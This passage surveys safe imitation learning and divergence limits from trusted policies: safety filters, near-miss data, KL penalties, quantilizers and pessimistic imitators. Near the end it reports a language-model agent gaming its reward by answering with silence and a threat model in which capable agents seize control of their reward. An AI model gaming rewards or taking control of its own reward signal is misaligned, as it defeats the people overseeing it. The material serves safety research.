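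Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that must balance a pole while driving to a goal, and on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs per task, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods, and no run with the cart had more than one. A method with no safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks. The filter's protection carries over to the real environment only if the model is accurate wherever it is certain, which Eisele and colleagues checked in experiments but didn't prove.

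### What 300 runs without a failure show

Engineers can also estimate the risk by running the policy and counting failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is less than 5% when p is above roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

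The rule applies to independent runs, not individual steps, because steps within a run can share the same conditions. An hour of driving contains 36,000 recorded steps, but if the road was dry at the first step, it was probably dry at all of them.

Test runs without a failure also limit the failure rate of only the policy that the engineers ran. If a demonstrator completes 300 runs without a failure, this limits her own failure rate, but it limits the agent's only when combined with a bound on how much copying errors add. The limit is not valid if engineers try many policies and report only the one that passed. If each of 20 policies fails in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 runs without a failure.

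### Wet roads and oily spatulas

The 300 runs also give little evidence about conditions they didn't include. If rain reduces full braking from 5 to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 meters to stop from 10 m/s. An agent that copies a dry-road driver and starts to brake 11 meters from the wall hits it at 5.8 m/s, and more recordings from dry roads won't help.

We can treat the wet road as a disturbance that weakens braking, but unlike a gust of wind, it lasts. If braking strength varied independently between 3 and 5 m/s² every tenth of a second, it would average about 4 m/s², and the car would usually stop in about 12.5 meters. On the wet road, braking strength stays at 3 m/s². The robust kernel for this range is v² ≤ 6d, which covers the wet road but makes the agent more cautious than necessary on a dry one.

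Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the same worst-case reasoning for robots that work from camera images, which don't show friction or weight. Their world model predicts a range of possible next latent states. An opponent network shifts this prediction toward failure, and the safety filter learns to avoid failure despite these shifts. One limit, measured by KL divergence, restricts how far the opponent may shift the prediction, and another prevents it from choosing states that look unfamiliar. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits using runs held out from training.

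Seo and Bajcsy first tested the LUCID filter on a simulated car whose steering randomly reversed direction. The filter wrongly classified 4% of safe states as unsafe and missed 5% of unsafe ones. Without the familiarity limit, it classified 38% of safe states as unsafe, because the opponent could produce impossible accidents. When they halved the KL limit, the filter missed 14% of unsafe states.

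In another test, a person controlled a simulated robot arm that tilted one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. Seo and Bajcsy took 100 successful recorded demonstrations and replayed each one 20 times from the same starting state, varying the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness. Only 10 of the 100 had no failures in any of their 20 replays, compared with 77 when LUCID was used.

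The filter reduced the share of failed replays from 47% to 11%, but the share that completed the task hardly changed, from 33% to 34%. In the replays that neither failed nor completed the task, the arm ran out of time. Replays are also a harsh test, since a person would have reacted when the block began to slide differently.

An imitation policy that was trained on 500 successful runs and reacts to camera images still failed in 42% of runs when the physics varied. LUCID reduced this to 24%, while a filter that used the world model's average prediction reduced it only to 40%. Seo and Bajcsy also tested a real robot that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, covering the spatula with different kinds of tape to imitate the effect of oil. LUCID reduced failures in this task from 44% to 13%. The calibration assumes that new runs resemble the held-back ones, so it gives no assurance for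 a spatula much more slippery than any in the data.

### Returning to familiar states

SCAS, a method by Mao and colleagues, trains an agent to recover after a disturbance instead of preparing for the worst one. During training, SCAS adds small random changes to a recorded state s. A learned dynamics model predicts where the policy would go from the altered state, and training moves this prediction toward s′, the state that followed s in the recording. SCAS weights each recorded step by exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))), where V is the estimated value of a state, so the agent learns to return to good states rather than just familiar ones. Mao and colleagues prove that in the recorded states themselves, the ideal policy for this objective takes only actions within the demonstrator's support, even if the dynamics are random.

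On 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping, SCAS scored a total of 810, compared with 735 for the next best method, 715 for an older method that returns to familiar states without regard to their value, and 473 for behavior cloning. When Mao and colleagues added random noise to the agents' actions during testing, SCAS lost less of its performance than three other methods did.

These scores measure reward, not safety. Recovery is possible only while the agent is still inside the viability kernel. If a car is moving toward the wall at 10 m/s and a gust pushes it from 10 meters away to 9.5, it can't get back to a safe recorded state. SCAS also depends on a dynamics model that predicts a single next state, and it may use the model where there is little data to check those predictions.

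### Favoring states with many safe actions

An agent is less likely to need a recovery if it avoids states where a small disturbance would be fatal. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) achieve this in *Viability of Future Actions* by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions varied. They measure variety with entropy, which for n actions reaches its maximum of ln n when all are equally probable. A safe policy never takes an unviable action, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there.

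In a grid with four possible moves, an agent next to a cliff has only three viable moves, so the maximum entropy of its choice falls from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the agent maximizes its reward plus α times its entropy, summed over future steps, it tends to stay away from the cliff. A larger α makes it stay farther away but take longer to reach its goal.

Massiani and colleagues trained agents without noise and then tested them with random noise added to their actions. In the tests, the agents always took their policy's most probable action. One agent controlled a pendulum and earned more reward the closer the pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, where the motor was too weak to hold it. With a larger α, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and with a large α it sometimes learned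 to stand still.

No one has yet proved how much noise a given α protects against. The agents also learned by failing in simulation which actions were fatal. An agent with only trusted data would have to count demonstrated actions instead of viable ones. It would avoid a safe stretch of road where every driver had done the same thing, because it would seem to offer only one option.

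## What near misses add, and the risk of copying them

Careful demonstrators stay so far from danger that their recordings hardly show where it begins. Suppose a driver approaches the wall at 10 m/s, always brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 25 meters away, and stops 5 meters short. Her log is equally consistent with a maximum braking rate of 3 m/s², which puts the edge of the viability kernel at this speed 16.7 meters from the wall, and with one of 8 m/s², which puts it 6.25 meters away.

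A near miss is a recorded run that came close to the edge of the viability kernel without failing. If a driver brakes fully 10.1 meters from the wall and stops 10 centimeters short of it, her log shows that the car can brake at 5 m/s² and that it could have stopped even if she had started braking 10 meters away. The log also contains hard braking, which the careful driver never demonstrated. But it doesn't show that the kernel ends at 10 meters, because the car might be able to brake harder than the log records. Engineers need a failure under full braking or separate knowledge of the brakes to establish that.

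### Inferring the edge from what drivers avoid

Inverse constraint learning uses safe demonstrations to estimate which states the demonstrator was avoiding. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) presents a method that uses safe runs, along with generated runs it infers to be unsafe, to mark unsafe cells on a grid. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that a demonstrator who avoids only the failure set has the same best policies as one who also avoids all unviable states, since anyone who enters an unviable state later fails. Safe demonstrations alone therefore can't distinguish the failure set from the states that inevitably lead to it.

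This is no problem for a safety limit, because the agent has to avoid both. Qadri and colleagues prove that the comparison recovers the unviable set exactly under ideal conditions. Engineers have to know what reward the demonstrator was pursuing, and she has to pursue it as well as safety allows, with some randomness in her choices. Engineers then train a second agent to pursue the same reward without constraints. The unviable states are the ones this agent visits and the demonstrator never does.

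If a driver in a hurry never brakes later than 10 meters from the wall, she probably can't brake later and still stop in time. But a driver who stops 5 meters short because she dislikes hard braking doesn't meet the condition, and if we applied the same calculation to her, we would mistake her preference for a limit of the car.

### Copying the approach along with the recovery

The near miss at 10.1 meters consists of an approach, in which the driver rolls toward the wall, and a recovery, in which she brakes fully. Both are in the trusted data, so a support limit allows both. An agent that copies her approach at 10 m/s but brakes a fiftieth of a second later, at 9.9 meters, hits the wall at 1 m/s. If the agent's braking point varies around hers with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, it crashes in about 16% of approaches. With the same variation around a braking point of 11 meters, it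 would almost never crash.

A support estimate can add to the danger by generalizing between nearby states. The log, which has ten records a second, shows the car rolling at 12.1 and 11.1 meters from the wall. An estimate that treats states one meter apart as similar also allows rolling at 10.1 meters. A tenth of a second later the car is at 9.1 meters, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 3 m/s.

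### Survival by skill and survival by luck

The driver who brakes 10.1 meters from the wall survives by skill if she can do it every time. The driver from the gravel example brakes fully at 11 meters but crashes in one stop out of 20, so when she survives, it is by luck. Her successful stops still look safer than the skilled driver's, because they end 1 meter from the wall rather than 10 centimeters.

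If 1,000 drivers brake as she does, about 50 crash. An engineer who keeps only the runs that ended well deletes those 50, and braking at 11 meters never fails in the remaining 950. An agent that copies those 950 runs still crashes in about one approach out of 20.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what imitating only successful runs does. If π₀(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrators take action a, Q(s, a) the probability of success after it, and V(s) the average probability of success in that state, then a perfect imitator of the successful runs follows

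π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · Q(s, a)/V(s).

Suppose half the drivers brake at 11 meters and the other half at 20, where they can stop even on gravel. The drivers who brake at 11 meters succeed 95% of the time, so the overall success rate is 97.5%, and late braking makes up 48.7% of the successful runs. The imitator, which copies the successful runs, crashes in 2.44% of approaches, compared with 2.50% for the drivers.

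Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. The relative gain from choosing differently in one state is the square of the ratio of Q's standard deviation to its mean, here (0.025/0.975)², or 0.07%. So when risky and safe actions both usually succeed, as they do in most trusted data, filtering for successes hardly changes the policy. The successful runs also benefited from favorable conditions, and the imitator "cannot re-create the luck."

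More data doesn't stop a learner from copying gambles that happened to succeed. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives an example in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. A third of the runs that earned 1 came from one of the gambles, so a learner given a target reward of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time, even with infinite data.

An agent that also values speed can learn more dangerous behavior from the same filtered data. Because no recorded run with late braking ends in a crash, braking late seems to save time at no risk. The agent then always brakes at 11 meters and crashes in 5% of approaches, twice as often as the drivers did. One way to check whether a run succeeded by luck is to repeat it under varied conditions, as Seo and Bajcsy did with their sliding block.

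### World models that have hardly seen a crash

Learned models of the dynamics can inherit the same bias. Drivers who record data for self-driving cars avoid a crash in most conflicts, so dangerous situations in these recordings almost always end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests the effects of this bias on 100 dashcam videos of real accidents. Two existing world models, Vista and GEM, received one image from shortly before each collision and the car's actual path, then generated a video of what would happen next.

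Half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, either the car left the path it was supposed to follow or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some videos the other vehicle vanished. A safety filter that relied on these predictions would approve many actions that lead to a crash.

The researchers then trained a model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 crash clips. It generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. The test videos came from the same collection as its crash clips, which gave it an advantage over the older models. But it generated false collisions in only 8% of 50 clips from that collection that ended safely, so it wasn't just predicting a crash whenever footage looked like the collection.

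They also drove a research van toward a pedestrian dummy in six trials and used each model to choose between braking and driving on. After the dummy had started to cross, Vista led to a decision to brake at 9 of the 30 moments tested, while the new model did so at all 30. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking at 3 of 30 moments and Vista at none.

### Removing actions that leave too little margin

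Engineers can filter the data by how close each action brings the system to the edge, instead of by how the run ended. For the braking car on a clean road, the margin is V = d − v²/10. The simplest filter keeps a recorded pair only if V is at least some number m in the next state. m has to cover the expected copying error, and for incrementally stable systems Cε/(1 − ρ) gives a value. With m = 1 meter, the filter removes the last part of the approach in the near miss. But full braking leaves V unchanged, so V stays below 1 meter during the recovery and the filter removes all of that too. An agent whose margin falls below 1 meter then has no demonstrated way to respond.

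A better rule keeps a pair (s, a) with next state s′ only if

V(s′) ≥ min(m, V(s)).

No action may take V below the margin m, or lower it further if it is already below m. The roll from 11.1 to 10.1 meters fails this test because V drops from 1.1 to 0.1. Full braking at 10.1 meters passes because V stays at 0.1. Removing approaches that fail can leave some states without any action, so engineers have to prune the data again afterwards. If V is exact, the dynamics are deterministic, and the agent starts in a covered state, then V can never fall below m or its starting value, whichever is smaller. This guarantee requires knowing V, which the demonstrations alone don't provide.

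The rule also rejects lucky runs if V allows for the worst conditions. On gravel, V is d − v²/8, so the driver who brakes at 11 meters has a margin of −1.5 meters, and the filter rejects her run even though she stopped safely.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a related filter for robot demonstrations. A classifier estimates the probability of success from each state, and the filter drops a demonstration if the average over its states is too low. An average is a poor criterion for safety because it can hide a near miss. A run with 99 states at 0.99 and one at 0.1, where it nearly failed, still averages 0.98.

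### Pushing the demonstrator toward danger

Demonstrations can also include recoveries without showing the demonstrator approaching danger if something else causes the approach. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, add a disturbance to the expert's actions while recording. Unlike random noise, the disturbance is chosen to push toward failure. At every step, their software simulates hundreds of possible action sequences, combines those that stay farthest from failure, and pushes in the opposite direction. As with random noise, the log records only the expert's own action, so each dangerous state in the recordings is paired with the expert's attempt to get out of it.

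A simulated four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles. The learned policy collided in 37% of runs when the disturbance could reach 30% of the control range, in 34% when it could reach 50%, and in 19% when it could reach 70%. Random noise improved neither safety nor success in this task. On a racing track that no policy had trained on, a simulated car drove 68 meters on average after training with the directed disturbance, 49 meters with normally distributed noise, and 26 meters with ordinary behavior cloning.

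Qiu and colleagues also flew a small real quadrotor through obstacles from 12 starting positions. It succeeded 9 times with their method and 3 times with behavior cloning. The cloned policy often backed away from an obstacle and then kept flying backward even when the way ahead was clear, because its training data contained few examples of backward flight.

These improvements were measured, but the method does not guarantee a limit on the collision rate. It works only if the expert knows what to do in the states the method creates. The experts were automatic controllers, and the racing controller gave poor advice away from its usual line. DAgger relies on such advice, so it did worse than behavior cloning in that task. Qiu and colleagues also warn that too strong a disturbance pushes the system into states from which nobody can recover. A driver who plans to start braking with 11 meters left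 and loses half her braking power would need 20 meters to stop, so engineers should make such recordings in a simulator.

### Learning from failures without copying them

Keeping only the runs that ended well discards the information in recorded crashes, but an agent shouldn't imitate those crashes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, use crashes to train only the value function. The policy copies actions from successful runs, giving each the weight exp(βA), where A is the value function's estimate of how much better the action is than average. An action that succeeded by luck gets a lower weight if similar actions led to collisions elsewhere in the data.

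The dataset had 200,000 steps, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. Steps from those runs made up only 1.5% of each batch used to train the value function, because a larger share could have made the robot too cautious. The smaller share also made collisions seem about seven times rarer than they were in the data. In three simulated rooms, the robot collided in 10.9% of runs, compared with 13.1% for behavior cloning, 12.3% for offline reinforcement learning on successful runs alone, and 14.8% when the policy also learned from the collision runs.

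Wang and colleagues call the reduction in collisions significant, but it is small for the number of tests. With 450 runs per method, the rates of 10.9% and 13.1% correspond to 49 and 59 collisions. If the runs were independent, two equally safe policies would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The results are stronger evidence for keeping failures out of the policy's training than for the claim that failures make it safer. The method also has no guarantee.

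Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, collect failures from the learned policy itself. They build a digital twin, a visual copy of a robot's workspace, from 100 photographs, and run the policy in it about 500 times per task with shifted objects and noisy actions. About 40% of these runs fail. A score h measures whether the robot can see the object, recognize it and grasp it, and a network learns

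Q(s, a) = min( h(s, a), γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) ),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor of 0.99.

This resembles the recursion in reachability analysis, but it uses the policy's own next action rather than the best one. A negative Q therefore means that this policy will probably fail, even if a better one could still succeed, which is what matters for near misses. If an agent always brakes 0.2 meters later than the skilled driver, Q would be negative during her approach, even though every state in it is viable.

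If Q is negative for a proposed action, the software changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest. This works only if Q slopes upward toward safe actions. An ordinary barrier classifier trained on the same data detected unsafe states nearly as well, but it was almost flat in 97% of them, so following its slope corrected only 7% of the actions. Ahmed and Begum therefore train Q to peak at the actions from successful runs and decrease with distance from them.

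On two tasks, picking up candy and moving an object into a bowl, the policy alone succeeded in 20–25% of runs and the corrected policy succeeded in all of them, both in simulation and on a real robot. By the rule of three, 50 real runs per task without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%. Some of the figures for the uncorrected policy can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5 runs. The twin doesn't simulate contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

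Ahmed and Begum describe TAIL-Safe's assurance as empirical rather than formal, and it applies only while objects are within 5 centimeters and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. Ahmed and colleagues, from the same laboratory, claimed an "execution guarantee" for their barrier method.

### Labeling the states before a crash

A failed run doesn't show at which step failure became unavoidable. A car may hit a wall because the driver never braked, even though every state from 30 to 10 meters away was viable. Labeling the whole run unsafe would teach the agent to avoid most of the road.

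Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, label such states automatically. They label every state in a successful run safe. They leave out a state from a failed run if it lies in the convex hull of safe states within a distance ρ of it, and otherwise label it unsafe. They prove that a state left out this way is at most ρ outside the true safe set, and is inside it if the set is convex within that distance. The braking car's kernel, d ≥ v²/10, is convex everywhere. The inside corner of a race track can make the safe set concave, and there a large ρ leaves unsafe states unlabeled.

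A classifier trained on the labels estimates the probability p that a state is safe. The policy then learns to minimize its squared copying error minus λ log p, where p is evaluated at the next state predicted by a learned dynamics model. This penalizes dangerous errors more than harmless ones. Braking half a meter too early increases only the copying error, while braking half a meter too late also lowers p.

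In a simulated race, the policy used only camera images and velocity measurements and completed 50 laps in a row after about 80 rounds of training. Ordinary imitation with the same interactive training never completed more than 10 in a row. The policy took 5.67 seconds per lap, compared with 4.81 for the expert. Cao and colleagues stopped training once the policy had completed 50 laps for the second time, so those laps are weaker evidence of safety. They also note that performance varied greatly between rounds. Their proof covers which labels are correct and does not show that the policy avoids the walls. It also assumes deterministic dynamics, because with randomness, such as gravel on the road, a run can pass through unsafe states and still succeed by luck.

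### Which unsafe actions a limit has to exclude

A limit learned from such data will be wrong in places, but some errors do no harm. In their 2021 work on learning safety constraints, Massiani and colleagues consider an agent that has a fixed policy π and takes the permitted action closest to π(s). If the permitted set K contained exactly the viable pairs, this agent would be safe and would change π as little as possible. The critical set consists of the unviable pairs that the agent might choose if K also included them. A pair (s, a) is critical if s is viable, a leads out of the viability kernel, and a is at least as close to π(s) as the nearest viable action.

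Suppose that in some state the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to stay in the kernel, and π proposes 3 m/s². The nearest viable action is 4, at a distance of 1, so braking at 2 m/s² or more but less than 4 is critical. Braking at 1 m/s² would also be fatal, but K may include it because the agent will choose 4, which is closer to 3.

The theorem applies when K is closed (it includes its own boundary) and contains the nearest viable action in every viable state. Under these conditions, the agent acts in every viable state exactly as it would with the full set of viable pairs if and only if K contains no critical pair.

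To prove that this is sufficient, let a be the action the agent picks from K. Then a is at least as close to π(s) as the nearest viable action, since that action is also in K. If a were unviable, the pair (s, a) would be critical, but K contains no critical pairs. So a is viable, and no viable action is closer. Conversely, if K contains a critical pair, the action in that pair is at least as close to π(s) as the nearest viable one, so the agent may choose it and fail.

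Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on the hovership, a toy model with one state variable and one action. The agent started with a cautious estimate of K, followed its policy within that estimate, and updated the estimate after every step. It collected 196 samples in 20 short runs and failed four times, the last time in run 15. The final estimate still left out 43% of the viable set. Yet the agent's actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average, and by 10% at most.

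The theorem is exact, but an agent with only trusted data can't use it to locate the critical set. Every critical pair leads to failure, so safe recordings contain none, and the hovership found the set's edge partly by crossing it. Near misses can narrow the search if they occur where the policy would otherwise cross that edge.

The critical set also depends on the policy. When Massiani and colleagues used a policy that picked actions at random, every unviable action available in a viable state became critical. The agent then had to learn nearly the whole viable set, and after 197 samples its estimate was missing 9%. An engineer who retrains a policy has to check the limit again, because the new policy may take unsafe actions that the old one never would.

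## Penalizing divergence from a trusted policy

Developers of language models have often used a softer rule than a support limit. They let the model depart from a trusted policy but subtract a penalty from its reward when it does.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. After the model has learned to imitate human text, developers train it further to earn a reward, such as a score from a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

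maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model before this stage of training. Without the penalty, the model may exploit errors in the reward.

The KL divergence of a policy π from a policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over everything π might do. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if 1 driver in 100 rolls on toward the wall and the agent always does, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Over a run, the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so 0.01 nats per token add up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

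The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. If the trusted policy brakes half the time and swerves half the time, an agent that never brakes has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Swapping the policies would make the divergence infinite. The penalty therefore mainly discourages actions the trusted policy rarely takes, and does much less to stop the agent from dropping actions it often takes.

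The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and a faulty reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The best policy then gives the harmful answer 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

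If the reference policy gave the harmful answer a probability of exactly zero, no policy with a finite penalty could produce it. But as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models usually give every token some probability, so the penalty rarely rules out any answer completely.

### What a divergence budget guarantees

Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster in a run with probability p, the agent causes one with probability q, and the agent's divergence from the trusted policy over the whole run is at most B nats. We can sort all possible runs into those with a disaster and those without. Sorting discards differences between the two policies, so it can't increase the divergence, and therefore

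q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

The table gives the largest q that satisfies this inequality.

| Budget over the run | Trusted policy: one disaster in a million runs | Trusted policy: one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

With a budget of 13.8 nats, which is log 1,000,000, the agent may cause in every run a disaster that the trusted policy causes once in a million runs. Making the trusted policy a thousand times safer helps little, because the divergence needed to make the disaster certain grows only logarithmically as the trusted policy's risk falls. To keep the agent's risk at one in 100,000, ten times that of the first trusted policy, the budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats.

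These limits can't be tightened without further assumptions, because an agent in a deterministic system can reach them by imitating the trusted policy's disastrous runs with probability q and its harmless runs the rest of the time.

A penalty indirectly limits how far the best policy diverges from the reference policy if rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the reference policy can gain at most 1, so the best policy under a penalty of weight β never has a divergence above 1/β. For β = 0.1, that limit is 10 nats.

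### Capping probability ratios

A stricter rule forbids the agent from taking any action more than κ times as often as the trusted policy would in the same state. Chance events in the environment have the same probabilities under both policies, so any run of T steps is at most κ^T times as likely as under the trusted policy. The risk of disaster is therefore at most κ^T · p, where p is the trusted policy's risk.

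With κ = 1.01, the factor after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, so a one-in-a-million risk can grow to up to 2.1%. With κ = 2, the factor passes a million after 20 steps, and the cap no longer limits that risk at all.

A cap on the likelihood ratio of the whole run works much better. If no run can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, the risk is at most one in 100,000. Such a cap also keeps the KL divergence below log 10, or 2.3 nats, but a budget of 2.3 nats without the cap permits a risk of about 20%, because the budget limits only the average of the log ratio. An agent can make the disaster 200,000 times as likely and stay within the budget, as long as it behaves normally in the other 80% of runs.

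### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the q-quantilizer, an agent that maximizes expected usefulness under a ratio cap. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top share q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy takes it. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

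This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the usefulness score leaves out, then

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under the trusted policy.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the trusted policy.

Suppose a delivery driver uses 100 routes equally often, and taking the fastest one does $1,000 of damage to a footbridge. The score doesn't count this damage. The driver does an average of $10 of damage per trip. An agent that always picks the fastest route does $1,000 of damage every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks that route one time in ten and does an average of $100.

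The guarantee assumes that hidden costs are never negative. If one route had a hidden cost of $1,000 and another a hidden benefit of $1,000, the driver's average cost would be zero, but a quantilizer that kept the first route and dropped the second would average $100. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee if hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden costs don't. If both are unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

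The forum post *When to use quantilization* explains why adding a bonus for common actions to the reward isn't enough. An agent that maximizes the total tends to settle on a single action, and that action may do enormous hidden harm. SPOT has this weakness because it adds λ log π_β(a|s) to the estimated value. A true KL penalty avoids part of the problem because it also rewards the policy for varying its actions.

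A quantilizer should choose once among plans for the whole run. If it chooses again at every step with q = 0.1, the bound on its expected harm rises to a million times the trusted policy's after six steps. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of trusted policy.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately misleading rewards, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human runs. In all three, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored well on the misleading reward but badly on the real goal, where the quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot game, which didn't meet the theorem's conditions. In the pinball game, which did meet them, the quantilizers performed somewhat worse than imitation.

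### When the reference policy is itself a prediction

All these bounds compare the agent with the trusted policy itself, but in practice engineers have only a model trained to predict that policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on KL divergence from such a model can fail even if the demonstrator would never do anything dangerous.

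Suppose a driver never accelerates toward a wall, but a model of her gives that action a probability of 0.1%. The model is almost perfect by the measure used in training, with an error of only about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the driver. Two policies can therefore each diverge little from the same model without being close to each other.

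The problem is worse in situations the driver never faced. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Observations then raise the weights of the hypotheses that predicted them well, and the predictor takes a weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

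Suppose the driver has never driven in fog. One hypothesis describes how she drives, and a second describes the same driving until the first fog, then whatever earns the most reward. Both fit her recordings equally well. If the second takes Δ more bits to specify, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

Every other hypothesis can be changed in the same way, so the changed versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. When fog appears, an agent can switch to the high-reward plan with a total divergence from the predictor of at most about 0.69Δ nats, however long it follows the plan. Most of that divergence comes at the beginning, because after a few such actions the predictor assigns higher probability to more of them.

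The theorem holds for any event that has never happened before and any target below the highest achievable reward. Some policy exceeds the target after the event, and its divergence from the predictor is at most the sum of three program lengths and a small constant. The programs describe the reward, the event, and a number computed from the target and the predictor's past predictions. The limit doesn't depend on how careful the demonstrator was or how long the run lasts.

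More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have yet to occur. The simplest such event takes more bits to describe after a million hours of driving than after one hour. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe budget hardly increases.

The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and it shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. That policy poses a danger if earning nearly the maximum reward requires dangerous behavior and the agent is capable enough to find the policy. Cohen and colleagues consider both conditions plausible for very capable agents, which could take control of how people assign them reward.

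KL divergence is still a better choice than total variation distance, which measures the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets the agent cause a disaster in 1% of runs, even if the trusted policy never causes one and the engineers know that policy exactly.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The more positive the student sounded, the more reward the agent earned. Each chat lasted 256 tokens. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats instead of penalizing it.

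With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short replies left room for more of them, so the teacher collected many such scores. It used much of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy with moderate success.

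GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs of chats and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. Longer chats with the same total budget allow less divergence per token, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same for 10 nats and rose for 20, so a low divergence per token can be misleading.

If an agent always does something and stays within 10 nats of a model, the model must do it at least once in about 22,000 runs on average. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model. The experiment supports the claim that a small divergence from a predictor is enough for an agent to adopt simple behavior that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the full theorem,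 and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, isn't catastrophic.

### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor's average with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator keeps the hypotheses that still have enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

Suppose three hypotheses give braking probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and give the remaining probability to swerving. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.8 and swerves with probability 0.05. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it asks the demonstrator for help.

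If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she would. An agent within B nats of the imitator is then also within B nats of the demonstrator, and anything she would never do has probability zero. By keeping more hypotheses, engineers can reduce the chance of dropping the true description from the set to as little as they like, but this makes disagreement more likely, so the agent asks for help more often. If the demonstrator causes a disaster once in a million runs, the limits in the table still apply.

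Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over infinite time. The agent could still ask with probability 1/√t at step t, which means about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and no limit on the total. It also needs an answer in time, which may be impossible for a car 10 meters from a wall.

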